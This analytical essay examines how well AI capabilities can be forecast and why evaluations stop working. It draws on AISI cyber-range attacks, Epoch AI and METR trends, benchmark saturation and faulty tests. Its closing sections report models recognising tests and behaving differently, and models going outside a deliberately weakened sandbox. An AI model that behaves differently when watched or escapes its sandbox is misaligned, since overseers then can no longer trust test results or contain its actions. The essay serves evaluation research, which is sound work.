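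AISI's paper on the exercise covers models released between August 2024 and February 2026, none of which finished it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* then reported the first complete attacks in April 2026.

| Model | Token limit | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
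| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Counting only complete attacks would have shown no progress for a year and a half, then a model that succeeded three times in ten. The average number of steps completed rose throughout that period. At the end, it rose by six steps between two models released about two months apart, so Mythos Preview still looks like more than an ordinary improvement on this smoother measure.

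The small number of attempts makes the jump look sharper. A model with a 5 per cent chance of completing the attack would fail all ten attempts about 60 per cent of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues could fix this for GPT-3 by generating more sums, but each attempt at the network attack can use up to 100 million tokens. Later results are uncertain for the same reason. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. The difference from the earlier version's three could easily be luck, although the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and AISI later reported three.

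The average number of steps completed would have given a rough idea of when complete attacks were coming. If all 32 steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies that it gets each step right about 95 per cent of the time and finishes 22 per cent of its attempts. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies about 98 per cent per step and a 46 per cent chance of finishing. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts and Mythos Preview finished three of ten. Both results are lower than predicted, as they would be if the later steps were harder, but ten attempts per model are too few to rule out those assumptions.

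The exercise has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off an alarm. A complete attack therefore shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network, but not what would happen on a better defended one.

### Choosing the measure in advance

A regulator needs both kinds of measure, for different decisions. To decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards now, it needs to know whether the model can complete an attack, because a company does not lose its data if the attack stops after 31 of 32 steps. The number of steps completed is more useful for deciding when to prepare. If a regulator had decided to start preparing once a model averaged half the steps, Opus 4.6's result would have triggered preparations about two months before Mythos Preview. With a limit of 10 million tokens instead of 100 million, Opus 4.6 would have averaged 9.8 steps, too few to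 trigger them.

Google DeepMind's researchers object that people may find a smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. They also point out that some tasks, such as writing a working program, have no obvious measure that gives partial credit. The first objection doesn't apply to "The Last Ones". AISI's staff had designed the route, so they could list its stages beforehand and were reporting steps before any model had finished. Testers could also have planned partial credit for arithmetic in advance, by counting the correct digits in an answer.

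AISI's hardest exercise to date, "Zero Energy", does not offer the same advantage. It simulates a better protected company, and AISI deliberately planted no route into it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The speed of progress surprised AISI, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Its staff had spent five months building the exercise, and a model solved it the first time they used it.

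Tests of single skills had shown a much smaller difference between the models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on network attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 per cent. On finding and exploiting software flaws, they scored 100 and 85 per cent. AISI used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that modest gains in separate skills can decide whether a long attack succeeds.

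When a test has no planned route, testers can't count the steps in advance. They could give marks for intermediate goals they expect any attacker to need, such as taking over a machine at the edge of the network. But a misconfigured router in Zero Energy let a model reach the protected services without taking over any such machine. A score based on that goal could have stayed at zero until the model was almost finished.

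## Whether the next generation can be forecast

Even with a measure chosen in advance, a regulator needs a rough idea of how future models will score on it. Forecasters have predicted the general level of the best models fairly well, but they have done much worse at predicting when models will acquire a particular ability. They have hardly any method for anticipating new kinds of ability.

### Predicting scores from computing power

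Early methods made forecasts from training compute. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), David Owen (2024) could use compute to predict the aggregate score on BIG-Bench but not the scores on individual tasks.

Suppose models master each of 100 tasks suddenly, but at different levels of compute. If they master about ten more tasks with every doubling of compute, the average score rises by roughly ten points each time. A forecaster can then predict the next average quite well without knowing which ten tasks the next model will master. This works only while models master the tasks at different times. If 40 of the tasks depend on one missing skill, the average will also jump when a model acquires that skill.

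Also in 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues looked for a measure of general ability in models' benchmark scores. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores along which the models differ most. That combination explained about 80 per cent of the variation, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. The rest of the variation includes models' unusual strengths, which a regulator may care about most.

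Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the best score that any model will have reached by a given time. Two of them fitted an S-shaped curve directly from training compute or release date to the benchmark score. The other four went through a measure of general ability. They fitted a straight line from compute or date, *x*, to general ability, *z*, and then an S-shaped curve from general ability to the score, *y*:

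*z* = *a* + *bx*

*y* = 1/(1 + e^−(*g* + *hz*))

The researchers measured general ability with either Ruan's first component or a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), which reflects how often people prefer its answers to those of its rivals. They sorted 38 models by release date, fitted each method to the older ones and predicted the best scores among the newer ones on six benchmarks. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points, a measure of typical error that counts large misses more heavily.

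| Measure of general ability | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods started from models' release dates. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release dates reflect both better algorithms and larger training runs, whereas their compute figures covered only pretraining. Release dates are also easier to get, since most frontier developers no longer publish their training compute.

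But a forecast based on dates assumes that developers will keep adding computing power and ideas at the same pace, so a long pause in training or a burst of automated research would make it inaccurate. The tests were also short, some covering only two months of new models, so they can't show how large the errors would be a year ahead.

### A forecast for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used their method to predict results on three agentic benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), Cybench (hacking challenges) and RE-Bench (machine learning research engineering tasks). Because they lacked some of the data for the first component, they used dates and Elo ratings.

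The researchers made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified because results depend heavily on the software used with the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the tasks with their own simple software and 62.2 per cent with the best public software known to use the same model. They predicted that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54 per cent with simple software and 87 per cent with the best available. For Cybench, they predicted 55 and 66 per cent.

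The best SWE-bench result was about six points below the higher forecast. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists the developers' own figures from December 2025: 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 80.0 for GPT-5.2 and 76.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. A forecast of no progress beyond 62.2 per cent would have been about 19 points too low.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than they predicted, because they had fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before the reasoning era. Their forecast for SWE-bench may instead have been too high because its curve rises towards 100 per cent. If some of the tasks are faulty, real scores will level off sooner.

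One fairly accurate forecast is encouraging, but the researchers were much less certain than the six points suggest. Their best guess for when a model would solve 90 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks was March 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

### A straight line with a break in it

Epoch AI has the longest record of general ability. Its Capabilities Index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. The scale assigns 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A later Epoch AI analysis instead separates reasoning models from other models. The best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best score among other models rose by 6 a year.

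Epoch AI calls extending such a line a "naive forecast", in its description of the index. Its published scores make it easy to check how two of these forecasts would have turned out:

| Line through | Model forecast | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 133 | 150 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162 | 162 |

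The first forecast would have been 17 points too low, which is more than a year of progress at the new rate. The second would have been almost exactly right, with some luck, since Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166. Forecasters at the time would also have had slightly different scores, because Epoch AI keeps revising the index. Still, the two results suggest that a trend can give good forecasts for a year or so and then fail badly when developers find a new way of improving models.

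The index is smooth partly because of how Epoch AI constructs it. The line of best scores can never fall, since it includes only models that beat all earlier ones. Combining many benchmarks also hides jumps on any single benchmark. If a new model went from 10 to 90 per cent on one benchmark out of 40, a plain average would rise by two percentage points. Epoch AI uses a more elaborate calculation, but a lone jump would have a similarly small effect.

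None of this forces the line to be straight. Epoch AI doesn't use release dates to calculate the scores, so the line could have shown a plateau or a leap, and it did change direction in 2024. The stronger reason for caution is that the index is too imprecise to show what happens at a single release. Between o1 and Fable 5, no new record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, while the 90 per cent interval for a recent model typically extends about 3 points either way.

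Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the break more thoroughly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, including the index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and checked how well each curve predicted later models' results, mainly over the following six months. For three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that kept getting steeper predicted almost as well, so it is unclear from the data whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up, and these two possibilities lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

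The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted the results best. The researchers had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so they could have missed a change. They also point out that the other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. A forecast of the "general" level may therefore be of little use for predicting performance on tasks whose results are hard to check.

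### Benchmarks that went from nearly nothing to nearly everything

Individual benchmarks have been much less predictable. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games that a model has to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the same model scored 99.9 per cent with a different setup. ARC Prize's standard test removes a model's internal reasoning after every move, so that companies' models can be compared on equal terms, while the other setup let Astra keep it. A forecaster who predicted Astra's ability perfectly could still have missed its score by 37 points by assuming the wrong setup. The gain under the standard test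 was still very large. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calling Astra "a meaningful step change", although the organisation cautioned that closed, rule-bound puzzles don't represent the real world.

Scores on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest problems, followed a similar course. The best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports intermediate scores of below 10 per cent for Opus 4.5, about 75 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 88 per cent for Fable 5.

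Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 are only 12.5 points apart on Epoch AI's index, which is less than a year of progress at the frontier. As in the earlier example of equally difficult tasks, a steady rise in ability can take models from the bottom of a benchmark's range to the top in that time.

It is hard to predict when such a rise will come because scores near zero contain too little information to show how steep it will be. Suppose a model with an index score of 155 gets 0.5 per cent on a new benchmark, and later scores will follow an S-shaped curve. If the curve is shallow, with *h* = 0.3 in the formula above, models will reach 50 per cent when the index has risen another 18 points, which would take 15 months at 14 points a year. If it is steep, with *h* = 1, they will need only about 5 points, which would take less than five months.

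Easier versions of the same task would help with forecasting, because some models would already be solving them. But someone would have to write those versions before the ability appeared, and make them similar enough to the hard ones.

### How fast time horizons double

METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem because it combines short tasks with long ones. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the length of tasks models complete half the time rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

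The doubling time depends on which models one compares. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, doubling about every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it grew eighteenfold in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half. If the slower rate held for another year, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 45 hours, roughly one working week. At the faster rate, it would reach about 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks.

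The last value is also very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since o1 is almost five months with the lower figure and about two months with the upper one. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the researchers had few tasks left that could show its limit. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The later estimate for Claude Mythos Preview has the same problem. METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours, which is not enough to calculate a precise growth rate.

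A model's measured horizon also depends on the success rate required. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that completing half of one's tasks is a low standard and that the tasks cover only software. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, about the same as older models. METR estimates horizons by fitting a logistic curve to success rates against the logarithm of task length. If success follows such a curve, those two figures imply a horizon of about two minutes at 95 per cent.

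In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the whole measure is unsound. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work: all can be scored by computer, none involve other agents, and few punish mistakes or limit resources. Witkin also thinks METR based its human working times on too few people, who were too similar to its own staff.

The criticism of the working times is less damaging to forecasts of growth than it seems. If those people took twice as long on every task as a typical professional, METR would overstate each horizon by a factor of two but still get the doubling time right. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones. That is possible, since skilled people who will spend days on a test are harder to find. The unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem, because models may be improving more slowly at work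 with unclear goals.

Estimates for hacking have changed quickly too. AISI first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It later revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded even that trend. Task length grows nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. An authority that planned around the first estimate would have prepared for tasks at most about half as long as those models could complete a year later.

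### Forecasting the general level in late 2026

The straight line that predicted Fable 5 may already be out of date. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic with access to internal data and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers a range of 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

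The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them around twelve times as productive, but METR gave these answers very little weight.

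Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

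Epoch AI's public scores suggest that Anthropic also had some catching up to do. Its models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, when they were three points behind GPT-5. They gained 22 points a year from then until Fable 5, or 18 if the period ends with Claude Opus 5, released six weeks later. A company that starts behind can speed up for a while without speeding up the frontier, and the best score from any developer kept rising at its earlier rate during this period.

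In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models in the most recent months could have seen a single step at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out. If he is right, anyone who follows only released models, including an authority without access to internal results, will notice an acceleration several months late.

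Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning either. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work and has little confidence in this conclusion.

The assessment also surprised people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Both expectations were below METR's central figure, though the top of Greenblatt's range is at the edge of what METR considers plausible.

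Forecasts of useful work seem to err in the opposite direction, by predicting faster progress than has occurred. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares well-known forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or the scenario *AI 2027* implied. But Mowshowitz, looking at the speed of AI research, says progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

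Both could be right, because they measure different things. Anthropic's index consists of well-specified tasks, while Naam's data come from ordinary work with all its complications. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had published less than OpenAI, so a difference between the companies could also explain part of the gap.

A test by Epoch AI supports Naam. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though two had the highest scores on its index. An accurate forecast of the index can therefore still mislead a labour ministry that wants to know when AI will replace office workers.

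Forecasting the index itself a year ahead seems reasonable if the forecaster allows for a wide range. By METR's estimates, a developer that used to gain 13 points a year would gain between 14 and 38.

### Dating a particular ability

Forecasting when models will gain an ability requires estimating both how fast they are improving and how good they must be to have it, and errors in the two estimates add up. Suppose the best model scores 162 on the index, and a dangerous ability should appear at around 175. Models would reach that score in eleven months at 14 points a year, or in less than six if the pace doubled. If the critical score were also uncertain by five points either way, the date could be anywhere from three to fifteen months away.

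Real forecasts have been less precise than that. Pimpale and colleagues' best guess for when models would match human experts on RE-Bench was December 2026, but their 95 per cent interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They also guessed December 2026 for a score of 90 per cent on Cybench with good elicitation, and that interval ran from April 2026 to April 2029. Both intervals extend much further after the best guess than before it, so they considered a long delay more likely than an equally early arrival.

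Even people with inside access may disagree about whether an ability has already arrived. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July 2026 was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR could not be more certain, even though it drew on private data and published the review nearly four months after that date.

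A forecaster can't expect to predict an event to the month if evaluators can't agree on when it happened. Narrower questions, such as when a model will first complete a particular attack on a simulated network, are easier to settle. But a regulator would learn less from the answer, because a real attacker won't face exactly that network.

### Forecasting new kinds of ability

The newest models improved unevenly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compares Claude Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 per cent on FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, up from 56.3 per cent, and 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 per cent. Anthropic says the model improved at controlling robots even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for.

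Someone extending the trend in Epoch AI's index would have had no reason to expect the biggest gain to be in robotics. Yann LeCun had said that today's models were weakest at dealing with the physical world. Success with a simulated robot doesn't resolve his objection, but the size of the gain shows how quickly a known weakness can shrink.

Models with similar general ability can also have different strengths. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 per cent at automating business workflows, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 51.4 and GPT-6 Astra at 41.4. On scientific work, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 64.8 per cent, behind Astra at 68.1 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, at 74.6.

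OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work and had more than twice Fable 5.2's pass rate on a set of legal assignments. These are the developer's own results, and companies tend to publish the comparisons that favour them. Even so, the two models have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, and nobody could have predicted the gap in legal pass rates from those scores alone.

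Forecasts based on general ability can extend to a new skill if testers have a benchmark for it. When Pimpale and colleagues tested the first component, they calculated general ability from every benchmark except the one they wanted to predict, and the typical error was 6.8 points. But they still needed older models' scores on that benchmark to fit the S-shaped curve, so the method can't forecast performance on a task that nobody has written.

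Looking at how a model is trained might give some warning of new abilities. If outsiders know that a developer has started using reinforcement learning on laboratory protocols, they can expect progress there before scores improve. This wouldn't have helped forecast Fable 5.2's results on robot tasks it wasn't trained on, and it doesn't help with the abilities that Pachocki expects from further pretraining but can't name.

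## Why evaluations stop working

A forecast of a test score is useful only if the test still works when the new model arrives. Tests of frontier models fail in three main ways:

- They run out of difficulty, so the best models all get nearly the same score.
- Their scores no longer show whether a model has the ability that testers care about.
- The models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

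Steady improvement will eventually make any fixed test too easy, so a test running out of difficulty is weak evidence for the reset view. The other two failures are stronger evidence, since testers can't always fix them by writing harder questions and may need a new kind of evaluation.

### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines how common saturation is among 60 text-only benchmarks, chosen from widely cited papers and from 61 reports that major developers published about their models. The paper defines a benchmark as saturated if its top models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably and are near the highest score that models seem able to reach.

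Their saturation index compares the gap between the best model and the fifth best with the variation that chance alone would produce. If the two models answer fractions *s*₁ and *s*₅ of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of the gap is roughly

SE = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/√*n*)

The usual formula would divide by *n*. The researchers divide by its square root, which they call the effective size, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. The index is then

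S = e^(−R²), where R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation. The researchers call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 92 per cent and the fifth best scores 90 per cent. The effective size is 20, the standard error is about 0.09 and R is about 0.22, so S is about 0.95, which is very high.

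Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Akhtar and colleagues reported the same figures in their February preprint and in the later version for ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

The count depends heavily on how the researchers set up the index. In the example, using all 400 questions instead of an effective size of 20 would have lowered S to 0.38. When they made this change for every benchmark, only 18 per cent stayed in the same category out of five. But the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92). The index is therefore better for finding the most saturated benchmarks than for estimating what share of benchmarks is saturated.

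### What makes a benchmark last

Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43 per cent were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant, but age had one of the most consistent effects in a second analysis that considered many features of the benchmarks together. Whether or not age matters, a regulator can't assume that a new benchmark still works, because many are saturated within two years of release.

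Keeping the test questions private didn't seem to help, but only eight of the benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a large difference. If four of the eight were saturated, for example, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere between about 16 and 84 per cent. The result is still plausible, because even when secrecy stops models from memorising the answers, developers can build models that are good enough to work them out.

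Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. To tell 92 per cent from 90 with the usual 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 1,600 questions, assuming that each one provides independent evidence. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, in which models try to find 1,829 already published software flaws, is about that size. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of them and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3. That gap is about seven times its standard error by the usual formula, so the benchmark still separates the two models clearly.

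Benchmarks written by experts also held up better than crowdsourced ones of a similar age. But Akhtar and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of expert writing from that of age, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average.

### Close scores without a ceiling

The index can be high even when models score far below the maximum. If the best model in the earlier example scored 10 per cent and the fifth best 8, S would again be 0.95, although both models would fail almost everything. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnant, rather than saturated, if its top models are hard to tell apart but haven't approached its ceiling. They admit that the two are often hard to distinguish in practice.

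Close competition among developers has a similar effect. If five companies' models scored between 68 and 70 per cent on the same 400 questions, S would be 0.98, even though the models still missed about three questions in ten. A buyer choosing among the five would learn little from the benchmark. A regulator could still use it to follow progress, because next year's models might score 85 per cent. For that purpose, comparing a developer's new model with its old one is more useful than comparing first place with fifth.

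A stagnant benchmark can become useful again when developers change their methods, for example by introducing reasoning or giving models tools. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, all the leading models scored within half a point of one another. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra made a large gain, which an authority would have missed if it had dropped the benchmark because the scores were so close.

When a test really has become too easy, a harder version usually solves the problem. Testers should run a few models on both versions before retiring the old one, so that they can compare the results. The main difficulty is cost, because each new version needs rarer experts or longer tasks, as METR found when models reached the limit of its time horizon measure. A new version may also become too easy soon, as FrontierMath's Tier 4 did after fourteen months.

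### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

Scores can also level off near the top of a benchmark because the test contains mistakes. SWE-bench Verified runs automatic checks on each bug fix that a model writes. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often fail have checks that reject correct solutions. Some of these checks accept only one way of writing the fix, and others test for behaviour that the task didn't specify.

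Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) covers an audit of the benchmark that OpenAI released in February. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, concentrating on those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had faults that could cause a correct fix to fail. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that wrote a correct fix every time could score as little as 84 per cent.

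The best models were close to that limit by the end of 2025. Anyone who took 100 per cent as the ceiling would have seen plenty of room for improvement, and could have read later scores in the low eighties as a plateau in coding ability.

OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which could raise their scores without making them better at programming. A model that remembers the published fix may even reproduce the details that a narrow check requires, and so pass where a better programmer would fail. Because faulty checks can lower scores and leaked problems can raise them, nobody can work out a model's ability from its score alone.

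To fix both faults, testers have to correct the checks and replace the leaked problems with ones that models haven't seen. They can keep the same kind of test, and making the problems harder would fix neither fault. Many benchmarks need such repairs, since Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 they studied. The repairs are needed whether or not models gain a new kind of ability. A careful auditor could have found the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified on the day it was published.

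### Tests that can't rule out danger

Tests of dangerous abilities have a different weakness. A written biology test covers knowledge that someone would need to build a weapon, but they would also need other things, such as laboratory skill. Testers can rule out the dangerous ability as long as models fail the test, but once models pass, testers know only that one obstacle is gone.

Suppose testers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would pass a written test 99 per cent of the time. If only 10 per cent of models without the ability could pass, a fail would lower the chance to 0.3 per cent and a pass would raise it to 71 per cent. A few generations later, perhaps 95 per cent of models without the ability can pass. A pass would then raise the chance only to 21 per cent, so testers would learn almost nothing from it,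 even though the questions are as accurate as before.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. At CB-2, it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

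That claim is weaker than a finding that the model lacks the ability. In June, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 had already described the model as able, without safeguards, to significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still short of CB-2. A question set isn't enough to judge whether a model provides "significant help" or "replaces an expert".

A developer could measure CB-2 more directly by running a human uplift study with teams of scientists. This is closer to the real danger, but experts are scarce and the results would be imprecise. Suppose ten teams work without the model and two succeed, while ten work with it and five succeed. Even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour more than one time in six. The developer would also have to decide beforehand which result would count as crossing the threshold, because otherwise it could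 describe almost any outcome as falling short.

OpenAI met the same problem in hacking, with Astra and the Critical level. Tests of separate skills are of limited help in deciding whether a model has reached that level, since GPT-5.6 Sol did well on such tests but failed AISI's Zero Energy exercise. CVE Rediscovery can't settle the question either, however many flaws it includes, because it measures how well models find already published flaws, whereas OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to unknown flaws in well-defended systems.

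Harder questions can keep these tests useful for a while, provided they cover something that a dangerous model would need and other models lack. After that, testers need exercises that resemble the dangerous activity itself. This part of the reset argument is sound, since an authority can't learn how to run or interpret a study with expert teams from a long series of question scores. But testers can see models approaching the top of a written test and start preparing the more expensive study before the scores stop being useful.

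### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early measurement by Needham and colleagues, who showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked the models which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall. It scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, where human reviewers scored 0.996.

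The models used clues such as odd formatting and artificial web pages to identify tests, and some named the benchmark. They mistook real use for a test more often than the reverse. A model that always suspected a test would behave the same way in both settings, so the difference in suspicion between the two is what matters for testers.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes more recent figures from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator examines the model's internal states during a simulated task, and a judge decides whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The judge found this in 32 per cent of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic released the models in that order between July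 and November 2026.

These percentages can't be compared with Needham and colleagues' scores, which measure how well models classify transcripts when asked, but Anthropic's own series suggests a gradual rise with a larger step at the end. Help Net Security reports that the 5.2 models also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

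Some Chinese companies' models share this ability with American ones. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### How recognition distorts results

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of situations that it treats as real and 2 per cent of those that it treats as tests. It recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 10 per cent of real situations for tests. It will then misbehave in 5.6 per cent of tests and 18.2 per cent of real situations. If the next model recognises 95 per cent of tests but is otherwise identical, it will misbehave in only 2.9 per cent of them. The developer could report that misbehaviour had almost halved, although the rate in real use had not changed.

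Anthropic's recent results raise this possibility. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. The table compares how often three models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox with how often awareness of being tested affected their choices in the audit transcripts.

| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Test awareness affected a choice |
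|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

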